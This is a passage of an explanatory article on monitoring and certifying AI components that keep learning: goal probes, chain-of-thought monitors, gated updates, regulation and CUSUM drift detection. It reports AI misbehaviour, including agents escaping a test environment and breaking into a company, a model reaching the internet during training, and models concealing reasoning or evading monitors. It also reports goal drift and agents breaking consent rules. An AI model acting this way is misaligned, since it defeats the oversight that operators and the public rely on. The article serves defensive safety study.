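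The researchers calculated the best moves on each decoded map and found that the agent had made one of them 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% on nearly open grids. Those moves are consistent with an agent that was heading for the right square but had misjudged where things were. For the drone, such evidence could show that a wrong turn called for repairing its navigation rather than replacing its planner.

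Some of the matches behind these percentages will occur by chance, because the agent has only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good on open ground. In most conditions, the real grid also accounted for the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. The decoded maps did better when the experimenters considered three to ten likely positions instead of one, but a move is also more likely to fit at least one position when there are more of them.

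Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It was better at predicting the first five moves together before the reasoning, but even then it got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the plan, but far too little to justify a handover. The map's accuracy also fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. A supervisor that wants early warning of a destination should therefore read the activations before the model reasons.

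### Whether the decoded goal drives the action

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network acts on it. The drone's planner may track the pad on every flight in case of emergency, so finding the pad in its activations does not mean the drone is going there. In the grid experiment, the prompt marked the goal square. Decoding the square's position shows that the model represented the assigned goal, but a model that had come to pursue keys instead might have represented it equally well.

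Engineers can test whether the agent uses this information by changing the activations and observing what the agent does. In activation patching, they run the model on a second grid with the goal in a different place and copy activations from that run into the original one. If those activations guide the agent, it should now move toward the goal's position in the second grid.

In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues changed the agent's choices only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the text positions that described the grid or at the position just before the move. Patching a single layer at the positions their probes used had no effect. The probes may therefore have decoded a copy of the information that the agent's choice did not depend on. By contrast, earlier work they cite found that a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had an internal picture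 of the board that did affect its predictions.

If the drone's planner changed its goal while an unused copy of the old goal still indicated the depot, the probe would wrongly show the depot as the current goal. An operator should therefore rely on a goal probe only after an intervention on the same network has changed the route as expected.

A probe can still help decide what to examine more closely. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full record to decide whether a person should step in. A false alarm from the probe uses only some extra computing.

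OpenAI tested the system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its own agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In this replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. Replaying a known incident is an easier test than detecting a new one, but in September the system also flagged a model within 15 minutes after it reached the live internet during training. Both results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the probes contributed.

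### What written reasoning adds

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this gives supervisors a rare chance to check the reasoning for an intention to misbehave. They also warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

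Unlike a probe, a monitor that reads text does not need a list of candidate goals. If the drone's planner were a language-model agent, it might write that it was going to the repair workshop, even if nobody had thought of the workshop as a possible goal. The agent might also write why it was stopping at the pad, which would help the supervisor tell a sensible adaptation from drift.

This helps only if the text reflects what determined the action. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later work by Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so text that omits the hint can still be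 useful.

### How informative the reasoning remains

This evidence is weaker for newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card as finding lower monitorability at most output lengths.

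Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast, a trade publication, gives it a controllability score of 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests.

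OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But if the flags depended partly on Astra's written reasoning, less informative reasoning could also have lowered the count.

More text does not always help a monitor. Exame reports a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card does not include the number of records or an explanation. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

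By contrast, an earlier OpenAI paper with 13 evaluations found that monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring actions alone, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing. A supervisor could run the reviewer both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raised an alarm. On the AISI records, this would have missed no more than 19% of violations, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

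A component may also behave differently in tests than in service. Exame describes an OpenAI study that measured how often six models wrote that they might be under evaluation. They did so in 57 to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5% of the real coding sessions studied. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from AISI's own pre-deployment testing that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

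OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines possible causes, including better base models and some changes in architecture, which allow a model to solve more problems without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and training on text that models have produced can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. A component that keeps learning from rewards or from its own output may therefore become harder to monitor while in service. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies, and Inc. Russia notes in its account of the study that control over the text does not prove deliberate deception.

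Further training may reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model's reasoning for how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's output. They report improvements in all three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable during earlier training. But reasoning can predict an output without explaining the goal behind it. For example, the drone's planner could write "I will stop at the pad" every time without saying why.

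### Probes for a component that keeps changing

A probe can stop working when the network changes. Suppose two of the planner's activations average (2, 0) on flights to the pad and (−2, 0) on flights to the depot. A probe that reads only the first activation separates the flights easily. After a month of learning, the averages might be (0, 2) and (0, −2). The two activations still separate the destinations as clearly as before, but the one the probe reads now averages zero for both.

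How quickly a probe loses accuracy probably depends on the kind of change. An agent that changes only through its memory keeps the same parameters, so the probe still applies to the same network, though perhaps to unfamiliar inputs. The operator can retrain the probe before releasing a software update, but continued learning has no release point at which to do this. AERA avoids the problem by creating a new monitor for each goal, in a format that learning does not change. Arghal and colleagues studied a fixed model, so their results cannot show how long a probe would remain accurate in one that keeps learning.

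The usual answer is periodic recalibration. Each week the operator could run the current planner through 100 simulated trips with known goals and check how often the probe identifies the goal correctly. If the probe classified 95% correctly at acceptance, chance would usually move the weekly figure by no more than four or five percentage points. A fall to 80% would mean that the probe needed retraining or that the planner's goal had changed. The supervisor would monitor the probe's accuracy as an assumption of the safety case, as Rushby recommends for other assumptions.

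Recalibrating the probe requires correct labels. If the operator labels a trip "depot" because the depot is on the order, but the planner has begun to prefer the pad, retraining teaches the probe to classify the new goal as the old one, and its measured accuracy could still be excellent. The operator should therefore include trips on which the two goals require different flights, and label each trip by where the drone actually goes. The operator can then use the retrained probe on ordinary trips, where the flights look alike.

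The operator also has to decide how often to repeat the procedure. When a planner learns from every flight, any flight could in principle make the probe out of date, but running 100 test trips after each delivery would be expensive. If the planner's changes took effect in batches, one recalibration per batch would be enough.

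## Allowing change only through checked updates

Releasing the planner's changes in batches also gives the operator a chance to refuse them. The drone can keep collecting experience from every flight, but its planner stays the same until the operator has tested and accepted a new version. Each accepted version has known behaviour, and if one performs badly, the operator can go back to the previous version. Supporters of this position think that a component on which safety depends should change in service only in this way.

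### Why learning in flight conflicts with certification

Aviation authorities expect developers to specify what their software must do and verify it before operation, following the guideline DO-178B, since revised as DO-178C. Wilkinson and colleagues explain why a controller that learns in flight doesn't fit this process well. Its parameters are real numbers, which can take infinitely many values even within a narrow range, so testers can't try them all. Testers also don't know what output to expect, because the output depends on a state that the controller reached through learning and that they can't observe.

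The difficulty affects only part of the process. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) sorts the guideline into 25 topics and judges six harder for adaptive software, including the requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. Providing source code or keeping problem reports is no harder than usual. Some developers told him that existing methods could satisfy every item. He agrees that they could write all the documents but replies that nobody has a measure or an earlier approval with which to judge whether those documents are good enough.

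When Jacklin wrote, the only adaptive flight control the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved for civil airspace used gain scheduling, in which the controller selects among stored settings that engineers have tested in advance. This works well for an undamaged aircraft but not for one that has lost part of a wing, because engineers can't prepare settings for every kind of damage.

More simulation does not solve the problem, because testing ten parameters at five values each takes 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, combinations and still leaves the values in between untested. A Lyapunov function can cover all the states at once, but Jacklin points out that it shows only that the controller eventually settles, not how soon, and that it relies on equations of motion that damage may change. Learning can also go wrong once the controller works well, because the remaining errors are so small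 that it may start adapting to sensor noise. Designers can prevent this by deliberately disturbing the aircraft slightly, which makes the control rougher, or by stopping the learning while errors are small.

A developer could also follow the guideline perfectly and still show very little. Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) compare a neural network to an interpreter that runs a set of learned rules in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*. Inspectors can verify the interpreter to the highest standard without finding out anything about the rules. The drone's planner could pass such an inspection the same week it began to miss deadlines, because the charging habit is in its learned parameters, not its code.

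Wilkinson and colleagues treat software that learns only during development as a much easier case. Its developers should show that the training data represent the intended behaviour, test the trained software on independent data, rule out dangerous behaviour between the tested points, and prove that the updating mechanism is switched off in service. In one fuel gauge, for example, a neural network estimated the fuel level from sensor readings, and engineers proved mathematically that its output stayed well behaved between the test points.

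For a controller that does learn in flight, they recommend keeping every learned value within a proven range and switching to a fallback if one leaves it. Their example controller keeps updating its parameters but uses the new values only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. Like a checked update, this separates learning from acting on what was learned. They conclude that the main difficulty is writing correct and complete requirements. They also wanted a way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes for testing, but knew of none.

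### Moving part of certification into operation

Rushby accepts that some systems will not be in their final form when they enter service, and proposes doing part of the certification later. This requires a different basis for approval from that of standards such as DO-178B, which prescribe the evidence but leave most of the claims and arguments unstated. DO-178B requires a demanding form of test coverage, for instance, but does not make clear whether this should show that the testing was adequate, that the requirements were good, or that the code does nothing unintended. Rushby would have developers state each claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them.

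For the drone, one claim might be that the planner makes an unnecessary charging stop on fewer than 1% of urgent trips. The evidence before release could be 300 simulated urgent trips without such a stop. If the true rate were 1%, 300 clean trips in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The argument also depends on the simulated trips resembling real ones, and the operator can gather evidence for this in service by comparing the two. When a new version arrives, the 300 trips no longer count as evidence, but the evidence about the landing sites and the fallback is still valid. Because the argument is explicit, the operator can see which tests to repeat.

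Rushby calls this "runtime certification" and says that it should add to assurance before deployment, not replace it. Some claims must be established before deployment, because the first evidence against them in service could be a crash. Testing alone can't establish them. Jacklin notes that certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion, and by the same calculation, showing this would take about three billion trials without a failure. Such claims need a proof like the one for the stopping distance.

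Alexander and colleagues suggest arguing that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one, an argument that suits an update. The adaptive system should behave the same wherever the conventional system is safe, and stay safe in some situations where the conventional system would not. Its extra abilities must also add no risk in ordinary conditions. The drone's operator could gather evidence by testing the new planner and the fixed planner on the same trips. Alexander and colleagues allow any difference in behavior that has no material effect on safe flight, since requiring identical behavior would rule out the river detour.

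### A gated update, step by step

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, describe a complete procedure for robots whose skills, such as grasping or placing an object, come as replaceable software modules. They treat every new version as a candidate and check its compatibility with the rest of the system in four respects:

- Interface: the other software can still call the module and understand its output.
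- Policy: the existing rules and permissions cover everything the new version can do.
- Behaviour: its rates of success, retries, rule violations and anomalies, among other measures, have not become worse in ways that matter for safety.
- Recovery: the system can still stop the module safely, use a fallback, or restore the old version.

The recovery check is the least obvious. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping module that succeeds more often because it grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so a monitor that checks single actions would not flag any of them. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for restoring the old version relied on the alignment check that the new module skips.

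Applied to the drone, the seven stages would look like this:

1. The operator registers the new planner as a candidate, together with a record of where it came from. It cannot fly anything yet.
2. Software runs the compatibility checks. An incompatible interface leads to immediate rejection.
3. The candidate flies simulated trips, some with strong wind, delayed sensor readings or a broken charger.
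4. The candidate receives live orders and sensor readings alongside the current planner, but only the current planner controls the drone. This is called shadow deployment.
5. The operator activates the candidate under conditions that depend on the setting. Flights over farmland might need no further approval, while flights over a town might need a person's consent.
6. A monitor compares the new planner's performance with what the operator expected, and the system continues, restricts the planner, alerts a person or rolls back.
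7. After a rollback the old version flies again, and the operator keeps the full record for investigation.

The operator can choose among the responses in stage 6 without knowing why a new version is performing badly. Rushby makes this point with an early NASA system for diagnosing jet engines. A crew has only four options: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or use the fire extinguisher. The diagnosis only needs to be precise enough to choose between them.

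### How well the gate worked

Qin and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated robot arm. In the first experiment, the compatibility checks examined 42 candidates, 24 of which had planted faults. They blocked 18 of the faulty candidates and none of the harmless ones. The other six had faults too small to cross the thresholds, so later stages had to catch them.

The main experiment compared three policies over six rounds of updates, repeated 15 times. The table gives the average results in the final round.

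| Policy | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Update immediately | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Update through the gate | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The gate prevented every unsafe activation, and the difference from immediate updating is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The benefit of updating at all is less clear. Refusing every update would also have prevented every unsafe activation, and the gated system completed only 1.9 percentage points more tasks than the one that never changed, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

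Shadow deployment found 40% of the problems detected before activation. It was the only stage that detected unstable retrying, which appeared under live timing but never in the isolated tests. When the experimenters disturbed an activated module with sensor noise, delays or unfamiliar object positions, about 80% of rollbacks restored a safe working state. Qin and colleagues estimate that without the recovery check the success rate would have been 58.3%, although they calculated this from existing records instead of running the experiment again. They also warn that their simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm may be touching something when the rollback begins.

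The experimenters planted faults of the same four kinds that the checks look for, so the results may overstate how well the method works. In another experiment, with three levels of strictness, the gate stopped every faulty candidate. But the paper also reports a rate of 54 to 64% that it labels "false acceptance", then discusses as the rate at which the gate rejected candidates, some of them harmless. If the discussion is right, a safe gate may also reject many good updates.

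A gate that compares each candidate only with the version now in use can miss gradual drift. One of the planted faults raised the anomaly rate by 4 percentage points and passed because the threshold was 5. If each update made the drone's planner stop unnecessarily on an additional 4% of trips, five updates could all pass and leave it doing so on 20% more of its trips than at acceptance. The operator should therefore also compare every candidate with the version originally accepted, and replace that reference version only by an explicit decision.

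### What regulators allow

The recommendations of Wilkinson and colleagues are not FAA policy. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and treats them as separate problems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers have frozen by the time of approval and excludes learning in operation. Neither document is binding, but both make it easier to get a frozen version approved than one that keeps learning.

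Since December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had statutory power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Under FDA guidance made final in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their effects. The plan may include automatic updates, so the FDA approves the process for making changes but does not require a person to approve each one.

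The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, whose providers must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of these duties would not apply directly to the delivery drone, because the Act leaves unmanned aircraft largely to aviation law.

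The drone's charging habit would be hard to fit into either kind of plan. An operator could announce in advance that the planner will learn better routes around the wind, but not that it will learn to put charging before punctuality. The unplanned habit would be treated as a new modification only if someone noticed it.

### Changes that cannot wait

A gate also delays useful changes. If the drone learns on Monday that a headwind has developed over the river, but the operator releases updates only on Fridays, the drone will waste battery charge for four days. This delay is usually tolerable for a drone, but a delay may not be tolerable for an aircraft engine in an emergency.

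Kurd, Kelly and colleagues argue in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* that even the limits on a controller may have to change in flight. An engine normally runs with a 6.6% margin from surge, a disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine, and with turbine blades at about 813 °C. If the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision, a margin of 1% and a blade temperature of 1,730 °C may be the safer choice, because a controller restricted to the normal limits would protect the engine but might not provide enough thrust to save the aircraft.

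Engineers could approve the emergency limits in advance and let the controller select them, much as gain scheduling does. This partly answers the objection from Kurd and colleagues, who acknowledge that an unexpected condition may still be a known one. But they doubt that engineers can work out the right limits for every such condition before deployment, so they propose software that assesses the risks and derives new limits during the flight. They offer a framework and outline its safety argument, but give no test results. The software that sets the limits would need at least as much assurance as the controller it limits.

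### Agents that change without an update

A language-model agent's behavior can change even when its weights stay fixed, as the customer-service agent's did when its memory led it to offer unrequested refunds. A gate that checks only new versions of the model would have had nothing to check during that time. Qin and colleagues say their method can treat a new model as a candidate, but their procedure starts from an agent whose core does not change. They concede that if the agent and its modules drifted together, it would be much harder to find the cause of a problem or decide what to roll back.

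The natural response is to give a version number to the agent's whole state, which Chen and colleagues describe as including memory, tools and workflow as well as the model's parameters. The operator would hold new memories in a waiting area instead of letting them take effect at once. Every night, the operator could test the agent with the proposed memories, including on cases where the customer has not asked for a refund, and accept or reject the new state. Each conversation would start from the last accepted state and discard its own context at the end.

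Limiting what the agent may remember would reduce the work. A customer's address or preferred language is unlikely to change how the agent treats everyone else, so it could take effect immediately. A general lesson such as "refunds lead to good feedback" would have to wait for the test. However, someone has to decide which memories need testing, and an agent could record the same lesson as a note on a customer's file, where it might take effect untested.

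The most obvious drawback is forgetting. An agent that discards its context may ask the same customer the same question twice and repeat a mistake it had identified earlier that day. Review also takes time, two hours a day if the agent proposes 40 lessons and a person spends three minutes on each. Reading the lessons one at a time may not be enough, because two lessons that are harmless separately can cause harm together, and 40 lessons form 780 pairs. This is a reason to test the agent's whole state, but the test will cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

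Rolling back a memory is also less clean than rolling back a program. Restoring Monday's memory on Thursday removes the bad lesson along with three days of correct information, unless the operator stored the two separately. The rollback also doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid.

Versioning cannot control what happens between resets. An agent that works on one task for many hours keeps adding to its context, and every addition can affect its next action. The operator could reset it every hour, but the agent would then lose track of the task unless it was given a summary of its progress, and that summary would be a new, unchecked memory.

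## Can drift be detected before it does harm?

A language-model agent can drift between one checked version and the next, so the operator also has to watch for changes as they happen. Whether the operator detects drift in time depends on how fast the component drifts and how much damage it can do before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm.

### Goal drift in a simulated trading firm

Later experiments on goal drift in language-model agents build on one by Arike and colleagues, in which an agent managed a fictional firm's investments. The agent's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context) gave it one of two goals, maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The two goals called for different stocks, so each purchase was evidence of which goal the agent was pursuing.

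The experimenters then pressured the agent to pursue the other goal. It received emails from dissatisfied investors, news about more successful competitors and distracting technical questions, but nobody told it to change its goal. Once it began to drift, it also received news articles that praised its new strategy.

The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without pressure. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in line with its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, would score 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding an instruction to pursue that goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

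In a harder test, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, as a step towards its real one, and then switch back without a reminder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64, in runs that filled more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of context. The agents were worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones, so a monitor that checked only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

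Context length does not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less. They suspect that agents drift because they tend to imitate earlier actions in their context, but most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar finding from a simulated vending-machine business, where every model had some runs that went badly wrong, with no clear relation to how full the context was. An operator therefore can't use context length alone as a warning sign.

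The models in the trading experiment date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Arike and colleagues advise against using their tests to compare newer models, because the best agent already drifted too little for the tests to measure reliably.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted during 30 quarters of pressure. An operator using only this test would have accepted them all.

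The experimenters then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. The system prompt still contained the original goal. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

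When the inherited run also contained a temporary goal that had lasted 32 quarters, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered within ten quarters. The others invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. How well a model followed the system prompt did not predict whether it would recover. Qwen3-235B came third in a test of whether models follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it, but it was among the models that inherited drift most readily.

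The effect also depends on the task. *Inherited Goal Drift* includes a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. When models took over a run that had already drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably. The experimenters suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran each condition only five times, so it is hard to know which setting is the better guide to deployed agents.

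Inherited drift enters at a known moment, when one agent receives another's records. The operator can test the new agent with those records in its context before giving it control, since a test with an empty context would miss the drift.

Another of the experiments shows why a monitor has to compare behaviour with the current objective as well as with past behaviour. After 15 quarters, the experimenters changed the goal in the system prompt, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. A monitor that looks only for changes in behaviour would have missed this, because the models were still behaving as they had before.

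### Coding agents under value conflict

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in small but realistic software projects. In each run, the agent had 12 programming tasks and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one instruction favoured convenience over security by requiring the agent to write the passwords of test accounts directly into the program. The existing code contained comments against the instruction, some written as friendly advice and others as warnings from auditors.

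The agents drifted mostly towards security and privacy. GPT-5 mini, told to favour speed over repeated security checks, broke that instruction in none of its ten runs on the first task and in all ten by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed or convenience, the agents drifted little. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception on privacy, because the comments persuaded it to export user records without anonymising them. Some violations also occurred without any pressure, but a language-model judge found no sign that these were deliberate, so they may have been plain failures to follow the instruction.

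An operator who checked the agent after its first task would have learned nothing about its ninth. But a supervisor could have caught the first violation by running a simple text search after every task to check whether the agent had obeyed. The experiment used only three pairs of values and ten runs per condition, and its instructions were somewhat artificial so that they would be easy to check.

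### Signs that come before the harm

A visible stage sometimes precedes harm. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a small asset management firm in Hong Kong whose agent had to email a quarterly update, but only to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main comparison, 14 of the firm's 415 contacts qualified. A simulated manager sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never permitted the agent to relax any condition.

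In all 15 runs where the prompt included the conditions, the agent searched for contacts who did not meet them. It emailed such contacts in only two or four of those runs (the paper gives both figures). When the prompt left out the conditions, the agent emailed such contacts in 13 of 15 runs.

A supervisor monitoring the searches would have been warned before any email was sent, but at least 11 of the 15 warnings would not have been followed by a breach. A wide search may be harmless, so it makes sense to check the recipient list before the agent sends anything. Voroshilov tested such a check with three other controls, and together they prevented every unlawful email. Most runs used a single DeepSeek model, so other agents may not show the same gap between searching and acting.

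An agent's own statement of its goal is a less dependable sign of drift. In the trading experiment, agents that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal when asked. But *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) separately measures cases where models restate their constraints correctly and break them anyway. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes agents whose goal has disappeared from their context from those that still have it but attach it to the wrong object. Repeating the goal should help the first kind of agent more than the second.

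### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A single off-goal action is sometimes weak evidence of drift, because the component made a few mistakes even when the operator accepted it. Suppose the drone's planner made an unnecessary charging stop on 2% of trips during acceptance, perhaps because it misjudged the wind, and the operator wants to know if the rate has risen to 6%. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method E. S. Page introduced in 1954, can detect such a change by keeping a running total of the evidence.

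Each trip adds a score, the logarithm of how much more likely the observation is at the 6% rate than at the 2% rate:

- An unnecessary stop adds ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.0986.
- A trip without one adds ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.0417.

The monitor resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold h. One unnecessary stop raises the total by more than 26 normal trips lower it. At the 2% rate there is one such stop in 50 trips, so the total tends to fall. At 6% there is one in about 17, so it tends to rise. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that without the reset, a long good record would leave the total far below zero, and after a change it would first have to climb back to zero.

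*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives two results that help the operator choose the threshold. The average number of observations before a false alarm is at least eʰ, and the average detection delay is about h/I, where I is the average score per observation after the change. For the planner,

I = 0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267

A threshold of 9.21 therefore gives at least 10,000 trips between false alarms on average, and a detection delay of about 340 trips (9.21/0.0267). At ten trips a day per drone, a single drone would take about five weeks to reveal the change, and a fleet of 50 with the same planner would reveal it within a day. If each drone learned separately, however, combining their trips could hide a change in one of them.

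In this example, the true average is several hundred thousand trips between false alarms, far more than the guaranteed 10,000. An operator who set the threshold by simulation could therefore lower it to about 5, which would roughly halve the delay and still leave about 10,000 trips between false alarms.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points out that, for a given rate of false alarms, no detector can reduce the detection delay below a certain minimum, and that CUSUM approaches this minimum as false alarms become rarer.

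### What slower drift does to the delay

The delay depends heavily on the size of the change. The table shows the delay if the operator keeps the same monitor, designed for a rise from 2% to 6%, but the rate rises by less. The figures for 4% and 3% come from a fuller calculation that includes the resets, because h/I is inaccurate when the total hardly rises.

| Rate of unnecessary stops after the change | Average score per trip | Average delay | Extra unnecessary stops before the alarm |
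|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | +0.027 | about 340 trips | 14 |
| 4% | +0.004 | about 1,200 trips | 24 |
| 3% | −0.007 | about 10,000 trips | 100 |

At 3% the total still tends to fall, and only a run of bad luck can push it over the threshold. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that in this case the delay grows as a power of the interval between false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 86 trips to the delay at 6%, but more than doubles the delay at 3%. With the same threshold, a monitor designed for a rise to 3% would detect that change in roughly 4,000 trips. An operator who doesn't know how large the change will be can run several monitors side by side, but each one adds false alarms.

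A gradual rise causes a similar problem. If the rate climbs evenly from 2% to 6% over 4,000 trips, the total tends to fall until the rate passes 3.65%, after 1,650 trips.

The harm done before the alarm, shown in the last column, matters more than the delay. The small change does more of it than the large one because it goes unnoticed for much longer. Even so, 100 unnecessary charging stops may do the operator little harm. For an agent that can delete a company's customer records, a single off-goal action may do unacceptable harm, and no method that waits for a pattern can prevent it. The supervisor then has to check each action before it takes effect.

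### Short conversations and uncertain baselines

CUSUM needs an accurate normal rate. If the planner had made unnecessary stops on 4% of trips from the beginning, a monitor set for a normal rate of 2% would raise a false alarm about every 1,200 trips. The formulas also treat trips as independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a monitor for a language model may need to judge each output in light of the earlier ones. An agent may repeat a mistake because the first one is now in its context, and a cluster of repeated mistakes can look like drift.

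Agents also behave differently from run to run. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes running the old version of an agent several times and using the variation between those runs as the minimum detectable change. Any smaller difference between the old and new versions can't be distinguished from noise.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested CUSUM and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which models had to track quantities such as a budget or warehouse stock. The detectors measured possible warning signs, such as how consistent and coherent the answers were. When the models kept the full conversation in their context, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder.

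None of these signs gave a reliable early warning across the models. Consistency and coherence fell far less than accuracy, and repeated answers to the same question became more alike, so the models were often consistently wrong. The detectors mainly used averages over 20 turns, and the models had lost most of their accuracy by the time the first average was available. Şenol also calculates that a single 100-turn conversation can reveal only very large drops. The experiment concerned wrong answers, not changed goals, and used older models such as GPT-4o mini. But the same limit on evidence would apply to an agent whose goal had drifted during one conversation.

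A monitor that learns what is normal from the start of a session may also start too late. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that agents in long coding sessions had drifted from their assigned persona, the style and character they were supposed to keep, within the first tenth. If goals drift that early, the operator should take the monitor's baseline from acceptance tests instead.

### Learned predictors of violations

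CUSUM detects a change that has already happened, so an operator who wants a warning before a violation needs a predictive monitor. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes one method, neural predictive monitoring. Software can often work out from a mathematical model whether a violation will follow within a set time, but it is usually too slow to use during operation. Engineers therefore run it in advance on many sampled states, label each state "safe" or "violation", and train a neural network to predict the label in a fraction of the time.

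For the drone, each state might include its position and charge, the wind, and the time remaining, and the violation would be a late delivery. In practice, such measurements are often incomplete and noisy. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) addresses this problem. Cairoli and colleagues note that a single reading may reveal too little about the system's true state, so the network has to predict from a series of recent readings.

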